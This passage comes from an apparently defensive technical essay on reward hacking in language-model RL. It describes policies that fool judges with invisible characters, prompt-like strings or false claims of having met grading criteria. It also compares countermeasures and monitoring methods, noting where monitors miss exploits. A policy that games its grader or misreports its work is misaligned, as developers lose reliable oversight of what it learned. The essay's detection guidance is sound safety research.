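To measure how much this matters, Li, Wu and Liu took the strings they had found to fool judges and discarded every one that contained a special-token symbol, a speaker label, a word such as "answer" or "solution", or a verdict such as "yes". The table shows the share of problems on which at least one string was accepted as a complete answer, before and after filtering.

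| Judge | All strings | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Omni-Judge was vulnerable almost entirely to text that imitates the structure of a prompt, but the single word "Okay" followed by a comma made Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of wrong responses, depending on the dataset.

The filter helps identify which strings matter, but the researchers say it could not be used to clean outputs, since honest solutions often contain the word "answer". The comparison may also overstate the benefit for Omni-Judge, because a smaller set of strings has fewer chances to succeed on any given problem. The result for Qwen3-30B is more striking for the same reason.

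They also tried a method closer to real cleaning on Qwen3-30B, removing special tokens and standardizing the whitespace in each string before the judge received it. The false positive rate went from 96% to 97%, a difference they attribute to sampling.

Any filter can safely delete only what doesn't change the meaning of an answer, and words do change it. "Okay," is worthless as a complete answer but normal at the start of one. Telling these cases apart requires judging whether the rest of the answer is any good, which is the grader's job.

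Policies do learn to write such text. In the runs with the ordinary Qwen3-30B judge, more than 200 of the accepted wrong answers were plain-word phrases similar to "You are a helpful assistant". *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the grading criteria even when the requested explanation was missing. When regrading, the researchers made the judge quote supporting text for each criterion and withdrew credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. When ordinary words cause the judge to accept a wrong answer, developers have to change the judge, for example by retraining it on wrong answers of this kind.

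### What to do with an artifact

Once a program can detect an artifact, developers have four main choices. They can clean only the grader's copy without giving the policy any signal about the artifact, subtract a penalty from the reward, reject the answer, or clean both the graded text and the text that users receive.

The first three give the policy quite different signals. Suppose GRPO compares eight answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Four are correct, and one of those four contains a narrow no-break space.

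| Treatment | Advantage of the answer with the character | Advantage of the other correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Silent cleaning | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | +0.84 | +1.05 |
| Rejection (reward of 0) | −0.77 | +1.29 |

Silent cleaning removes the incentive to add the character, because an answer scores the same with or without it. But it doesn't train the policy to stop using the character. If 5% of otherwise identical answers contained the character before training, the KL formula given earlier implies that about 5% still would at the optimum.

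The policy also never learns from the cleaned copy, because GRPO adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the policy produced, including any stray characters. Users then receive those characters in the raw output. If developers reuse raw outputs as training data, the next model can learn to produce the characters too. Ordinary data cleaning may not prevent this, since the invisible marks that Li, Eichler and colleagues put in documents survived six standard pipelines, including C4 and FineWeb.

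**A penalty** discourages the character directly. By the same formula, a penalty of 0.1 reduces the odds of an affected answer to about a seventh of what they would otherwise be when β is 0.05, and practically eliminates the character when β is 0.001.

In a real run, the effect of the penalty varies from group to group. It barely matters in the table, but if all eight answers were correct, it would be the only difference between them, and dividing by the standard deviation would give the penalized answer an advantage of −2.65. A false alarm would then strongly discourage a correct Persian answer for containing a necessary non-joiner. A penalty also works only on characters that the detector covers. If the grader rewards any of several invisible characters, the policy can still earn the bonus with one that the detector misses.

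Graders commonly reject answers that break a required format. In *Magistral* (2025), a mathematics answer without a box around the final result gets a reward of 0 and no further grading. The same happens to a code answer without a properly marked code block. An answer that meets the format requirements gets 0.1 and goes on to the next check.

That 0.1 has a drawback. If every answer in a group is wrong, the policy can still gain by getting the format right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends multiplying instead of adding:

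$$r = \text{correctness} \times \text{format}$$

If the reward multiplies a correctness score by a format score, and each is 0 or 1, a wrong answer scores 0 however tidy it is. The advice to multiply the scores came after a model earned points for format while failing the problems.

Rejecting an output for a trivial fault is wasteful. In the example above, rejection changes the advantage from +1.00 to −0.77, and GRPO applies that to the correct reasoning as well as the space. Rejection makes more sense when the output contains text that an honest answer should never need, such as chat markers in the middle of a proof.

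**Cleaning both copies** means running the same cleaner on the graded text and on the text users receive. Both then start from the same string, so a character that users never receive cannot earn a reward. The model may still have a habit of producing such characters, and if so, they will reappear for anyone who runs it without the cleaner. The cleaner's mistakes also reach users, so it must change the text as little as possible. NFC and a few selected deletions are reasonable for delivered text, but NFKC and lookalike skeletons are not.

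A developer can combine these choices, for example by cleaning both copies of the text, adding a small penalty for characters with no legitimate use in that language, and rejecting only outputs that imitate the judge's prompt.

### Paraphrasing before grading

A stronger form of cleaning is to have a language model rewrite the answer and then grade the new version. This normally removes stray characters, odd spacing and hidden markup without anyone having to list them, and it can also remove a favored phrase.

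Rewriting outputs before they are graded can reduce accuracy very little. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) asked judges to find the step at which an AI agent had gone wrong, then had DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrite the agent's reasoning at that step. GPT-4.1 was right on 61.1% of 285 records before the rewriting and 62.5% after it, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 58.6% to 58.9%. Neither change was statistically detectable. But DeepSeek rewrote only one piece of reasoning per record, and nobody had written the originals to fool the judge.

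The benefits depend on which bias the developer wants to remove. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) studied judges' tendency to prefer their own answers. They had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and then judge pairs of answers, each with a choice and the reasoning for it. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right.

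Researchers replaced two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognized their own answers less often and more often chose the rival answer when it was correct. People who compared 500 of the altered answers with the originals rated them as equal in quality, so the improvement probably did not come from making the judges' answers worse.

The researchers then went further and had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. They expected the bias to shrink again, but the judges favored their own wrong answers more than they had without any paraphrasing. Mahbub and Feng argue that once the style was the same, the judges chose the answer whose conclusion they agreed with.

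The first result is encouraging for dealing with hidden formatting because it shows that a tiny change in wording can weaken a judge's response to surface features. The second shows that a different bias can dominate the judge's decision once the surface is made uniform. It also suggests that the judge should not do the paraphrasing itself, although the researchers did not test using a separate model to paraphrase.

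Paraphrasing can change the content too. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text, including scientific findings and radiology reports. If "may" becomes "is", the grader assesses a claim that the policy didn't make. A capable rewriter might also correct a wrong answer, which was the weakness of Su's reformatting test. Paraphrasing is poorly suited to programs and exact formulas because small changes can break them.

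Rewriting also adds to the cost of training, since a run with 512,000 answers would need 512,000 rewrites. The rewriting model would read any hidden instructions in the raw output, so the character-level steps should still come first.

Disruptions that need less compute can also harm honest answers. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tried splitting text into unusual tokens, on the theory that many attacks depend on particular token combinations. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested random character changes as a defense against fixed answers designed to make a judge prefer them. Inserting or swapping 20% of the characters cut the cheating answers' win rates to nearly zero, but changing only 1.25% did the same to the win rates of honest answers from GPT-4o.

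### Grading a picture of the text

Developers can also render the answer as an image and grade that. *When Vision Fails* (2023) describes either using optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the image back into text for an ordinary language model, or giving the image directly to a model that can process it.

A zero-width space leaves no mark on the rendered page, so it can't reach the grader. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) notes that OCR also filters out many near-identical letters, because it uses only their shapes. OCR therefore covers more than any list of characters, and it doesn't require a rule for each script.

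OCR is less good at interpreting oddly written text. Given an image of the string "Mex!(0", one system returned exactly those characters, where a person might have read "Mexico". A literal reading may be better for grading, since it leaves the judge to decide what the policy meant. But OCR can also lose indentation or misread a small exponent, so the judge may see an error in a program or formula that was correct.

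None of these sources measures how rendering affects reward hacking in text answers. The SVG experiments show that a grader can still read words in a rendered image, so the researchers had to delete the text before rendering. They couldn't do that if the answer itself were text. A screenshot of an essay leaves out HTML comments, but the grader can still read a sentence in the essay claiming that it deserves full marks.

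## Checking a training run for unseen exploits

Developers can also test a grader by stripping invisible characters and markup from a set of outputs and scoring them again. If the scores fall, the grader was probably responding to something they removed. Developers can combine this test with a character count, a second grader, and records of answer length and KL divergence.

### Scoring the same outputs raw and cleaned

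The developer takes a sample of outputs, makes a cleaned copy of each, and has the training grader score the original and the copy with the same prompt and settings. Each output is compared only with its own cleaned copy, so differences in topic and difficulty cancel out.

In a hypothetical example, a judge grades raw and cleaned copies of the same 500 outputs and accepts 310 of the raw copies (62%) but only 205 of the cleaned ones (41%).

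| | Cleaned copy accepted | Cleaned copy rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Raw copy accepted | 200 | 110 |
| Raw copy rejected | 5 | 185 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 115 outputs whose verdict changed. If cleaning made no difference and the verdicts changed because the judge is slightly random, about half of the 115 should lose acceptance and half should gain it. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the statistic is

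$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(110-5)^2}{115} \approx 95.9$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value near 95.9 practically never.

When few verdicts change, an exact version of the test treats the direction of each change as a coin toss. Lyu and colleagues used it to compare hard and easy prompts. In seven of their 12 pairs of runs, exploitation occurred in only one of the two runs, and each time it was the run on hard prompts. The probability of seven tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016.

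The test assumes independent outputs, so the 500 should come from 500 different prompts, not from about 60 prompts with eight answers each. The developer also shouldn't choose outputs because they scored well in training. A slightly random judge would reject some of those on a second reading even without cleaning, and the drop would look like an effect of cleaning.

In this example, the judge clearly reacts to something the cleaning changed. The cause is usually an artifact in the raw outputs, but the cleaner could also have damaged some correct answers. Someone should therefore check the raw versions of the 110 outputs that the judge accepted before cleaning and rejected afterward. If most are wrong, an artifact was causing the judge to accept wrong answers. Repeating the test with one cleaning step at a time would show which artifact was responsible.

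The test misses any exploit that survives cleaning, such as the phrase "Thought process:" or a sentence of self-praise. Su's reformatting test addressed visible headings and lists, which a character-level cleaner would normally leave in place.

### Did the policy learn the artifact for its reward?

The 21-point gap shows that the judge has a weakness and that the current outputs trigger it, but not that the policy learned to trigger it for reward, because the starting model may have written the same characters just as often.

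The developer can check whether training created the gap by generating answers to the same 500 prompts with the starting model and repeating the test. If the gap was already about 21 points, training didn't create it. If it was 2 points, and the artifact has since spread from 3% of outputs to 40%, something in training made the artifact more common. Lyu and colleagues built this comparison into their definition of exploitation. The share of outputs that matched a pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge had to rise at least five points above its level at step 0, in two evaluations in a row. Without this baseline, the judge's initial mistakes would have counted as reward hacking.

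A rise in the artifact's frequency could still be drift, or a side effect of a style that scored well for other reasons. The developer can test this by repeating the run from the same starting model with a grader that sees only copies of the outputs with the artifact removed. If the artifact spread because it was rewarded, its frequency should now stay close to the original level. If it still spreads, the cause is something else, such as drift or the style.

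One clean rerun isn't enough to rule out an exploit, because only half of Li, Wu and Liu's ten MATH runs with the ordinary judge collapsed.

The developer should also track the artifact itself in the rerun, since the policy may find another exploit. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of these reruns, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and a different pattern took over only 10 steps later than the original had in one rerun and 20 steps later in the other.

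### Counting characters across checkpoints

Zero-width spaces are invisible in displayed text, but a program can count them. For each checkpoint, the program should record the share of outputs that contain each code point. A total count would be less useful because one output with a thousand stray characters would dominate it. The program also has to read the raw output, since some logging tools trim or normalize text before saving it.

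Unicode assigns every character a category, and totals by category can reveal a rise spread over several rare characters. As with cleaning, these examples show that watching only the "Format" category is not enough.

| Character | Unicode category |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space (U+200B) | Format |
| Narrow no-break space (U+202F) | Space separator |
| Variation selector (U+FE0F) | Nonspacing mark |
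| Hangul filler (U+3164) | Other letter |
| Blank Braille pattern (U+2800) | Other symbol |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | Lowercase letter |

A monitor that checked only Unicode's Format category would have missed the narrow no-break spaces in o3's output. The Cyrillic а and the Latin a are in the same category, so only a count by code point distinguishes them.

Counting characters takes so little compute that it can cover every output, which matters for rare characters. A character that appears in one output out of 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 500. But among thousands of code points, some will become more common by chance, so an increase should persist in new samples before anyone acts on it.

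Counting everything avoids relying on someone happening to notice a problem. When OpenAI first investigated GPT-5.1's verbal tics, it included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked it to check for them.

OpenAI's later search for similar tics also found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Character counts can mislead in the same way, since a rise in zero-width non-joiners may only mean that more users wrote in Persian. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint avoids that problem.

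The count cannot show that a grader rewarded the character. It also misses HTML comments and white text because they are made of ordinary characters. The program should therefore count comments and hidden elements separately.

Checking early whether a feature tends to occur in good answers may help. Wang and colleagues compared the odds of finding the rewarded feature in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps of their experiments with planted bonuses. In the two runs where the feature was slightly more common in good answers, exploitation began at steps 68 and 116. In the two where its odds in good answers were little more than half those in bad answers, exploitation began at steps 460 and 478. This fits the idea that training first spreads a feature along with the good answers that contain it, though there were only six such runs in all.

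### Comparing the training score with another grader

An independent grader can catch exploits that cleaning and counting both miss, because nobody has to know beforehand what the exploit looks like. Huang and colleagues exposed the lone brace this way, using GPT-4o as the grader.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes running this check every 20 training steps. The policy answers a set of prompts unlike those it trains on, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the answers. The researchers track the gap between the two scores and the share of grading criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge does not.

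One check is to look for a gap between the two judges' scores that widens during training. A constant bias, such as one judge always scoring half a point too high, can't cause the gap to widen. But the check can miss a particular character that both judges favor, because both scores rise as the character spreads and the gap stays the same.

The main weakness of independent graders is that they can accept the same exploit as the original grader. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B and the much newer Qwen3.6 accepted "{" even more often than the fine-tuned checker that Huang's policy had exploited. A check of that training run with Qwen3.6 would have approved most of the braces.

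All three of those judges descend from Qwen models, so choosing a judge from another family should help. It isn't a guarantee, though, because the judges that accepted a single space in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* came from several companies.

Benchmarks graded by a model have the same problem. Wang and colleagues' self-praising policy had become worse at following instructions, but it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, while the policy trained without the bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge gave higher scores for the habits the policy had learned.

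*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the unanimous verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for each criterion. An artifact that fooled each model 20% of the time would fool all three only 0.8% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, but 20% of the time if the same answers fooled every model.

For invisible characters, an easier protection is to give the second grader the cleaned text. Even if that grader shares the training judge's flaw, the characters that trigger it are gone. When answers are checkable, a program can replace the judge. Lyu and colleagues used a program to compare the last boxed answer with the reference, and its results matched a blind manual check on 195 of 200 responses. The program failed on the other five because their correct answers weren't boxed, which is unrelated to the judges' weaknesses.

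### Sudden changes in length and KL divergence

Training software usually already records average answer length and KL divergence from the starting model, so monitoring them takes almost no extra work. Both changed sharply in the run that collapsed into "Thought process:".

Answer length can give an early warning. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers trained a model on a single harmful example that rewarded bare final answers. Its average answer shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 by step 58, mostly in the first 20 steps, and benchmark accuracy fell only afterwards. Shorter answers can also reduce running time. Lyu and colleagues' main runs took about 2.7 hours when an exploit shortened the answers and 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise.

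These records work well for catching a policy that has stopped answering, but a stray character in an otherwise normal answer would barely affect them. If the starting model would write a zero-width space at some position in one of every 1,000 answers and the policy now always writes one there, the KL divergence for the whole answer rises by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Averaged over a 500-token answer, that is 0.014 per token, which could easily go unnoticed among the changes from ordinary learning.

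A policy can exploit its reward even when the KL divergence is steady. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes policies that settle on a narrow set of high-scoring outputs while the reward improves and the KL divergence levels off. Each answer looks fine by itself, so the problem shows only in measures of the whole set, such as how varied the answers are.

A sudden change can also have causes other than an exploit. A policy may write shorter answers because it has learned to stop rambling, and reasoning models often write longer ones as they improve. The sensible response is to read some outputs from before and after the change and run the other checks on both sets.

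### Training a detector against a deliberate hacker

Researchers have also built detectors that don't need a list of exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against each other. The "Hacker" is optimized to get high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. The "Auditor", a small network, takes the reward model's internal state just before it becomes a score and estimates whether the answer got its score through an exploit.

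The Auditor learns what honest answers look like from the preferred answers in the original preference data. Its examples of exploits are Hacker answers that outscored the preferred answer, especially those whose internal state differed from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction.

The researchers tested it on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The exploits involved flattering agreement with the user, padding, and code written to game its tests.

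| Average score | Genuine answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The Auditor separated the two groups best. Elsewhere, the researchers report an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit) of 0.79 to 0.84 and error rates of 4 to 9%. Error rates that low imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same answers, so the figures presumably come from different test sets. I would trust the AUC more as a guide to harder cases.

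Beigi and colleagues also used the Auditor as a defense, multiplying each reward by the square or cube of its confidence that the answer was genuine. This preserves most of the reward for genuine answers and removes nearly all of it for exploits. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of code answers that gamed the tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4%. A method that looks for disagreement between reward models reduced it only to 36.4%. The researchers attribute this to biases that the reward models share because they learned from the same data, a weakness that independent graders also have.

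The Auditor could in principle detect an invisible character, because it reads the reward model's internal state, and the reward model receives the character unless its tokenizer drops it. But the Hacker would first have to write the character often enough to supply training examples. An Auditor trained on other exploits might not help, since detection transferred poorly between code gaming and the other two types (an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5).

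A more serious problem is that a reward model's bias towards a character would probably come from the preferred answers in its training data. The Auditor uses those same answers as examples of honesty, so it could learn to associate the character with honesty. The researchers acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other remedies.

### Working backwards from the trained model

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, starts from the finished policy and asks what reward would explain how it changed. For each prompt, the researchers mix one answer from the trained model with four from the starting model, and train a network to pick out the trained model's answer. The network's score for an answer then estimates, up to a constant for each prompt,

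$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

This applies the earlier KL formula in reverse. When the researchers knew the true reward model, the reconstructed scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with that model's scores.

One detection method splits the network's internal state into thousands of simpler features and looks for those that are unusually active in known examples of reward hacking. In three settings, the detector had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the training reward. In a policy that had learned to pad its answers, it found 22 suspicious features, which fell into groups such as restating the same point and adding needless caveats.

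If the starting model almost never writes a zero-width space and the trained model often does, the network in this design could learn to use the character as an excellent clue to which model wrote the answer. But the next step needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit, which people can't label until they have noticed it. The researchers also had GPT-4o name the features by summarizing the text that activated them most, and the summary could easily describe the visible words instead of the invisible characters.

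The reconstruction also doesn't distinguish habits that were rewarded from habits that arose by drift. A character that rises from 0.1% of answers to 40% contributes log 400, or about 6, to the reconstructed reward, whether or not any grader rewarded it. And the method can be used only after training, when the developer has already paid for the run.

### Asking a language model to look for artifacts

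The most direct approach is to ask a language model whether the outputs look odd. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) did this as a side check in a study of deception, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They had GPT-4o score batches of answers from 0 to 1 on token-level artifacts (such as unusual punctuation, repeated tokens or nonsense) and on repetitive style (such as identical openings), then averaged the two scores.

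Most averages stayed below 0.35, and the Llama models' scores fell as the models got larger. GPT-4o rarely found token-level artifacts, but it did find that nearly all answers from the smallest Qwen model began with "Unfortunately", even though the researchers had held the KL divergence close to 0.15 throughout training. Grading in batches helped, because a single answer that begins with "Unfortunately" is unremarkable.

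I doubt that this check would reliably detect an invisible character. GPT-4o receives the tokens, and a zero-width space might count as unusual punctuation, but the model may still not report it. ChatGPT left out most of the invisible characters that Li, Eichler and colleagues asked it to repeat. Averaging would also make a warning weaker, since an artifact score of 0.4 becomes 0.2 when the style is perfectly varied. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels for deception, but not for artifacts.

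None of these three detection studies planted an invisible character to see whether its detector would find it. A developer could run this test with little effort by adding zero-width spaces to 5% of a batch and checking whether the score changes. Lyu and colleagues tested their monitoring similarly, by training against a judge they built to accept any answer without a box. The monitoring detected exploitation from step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers.
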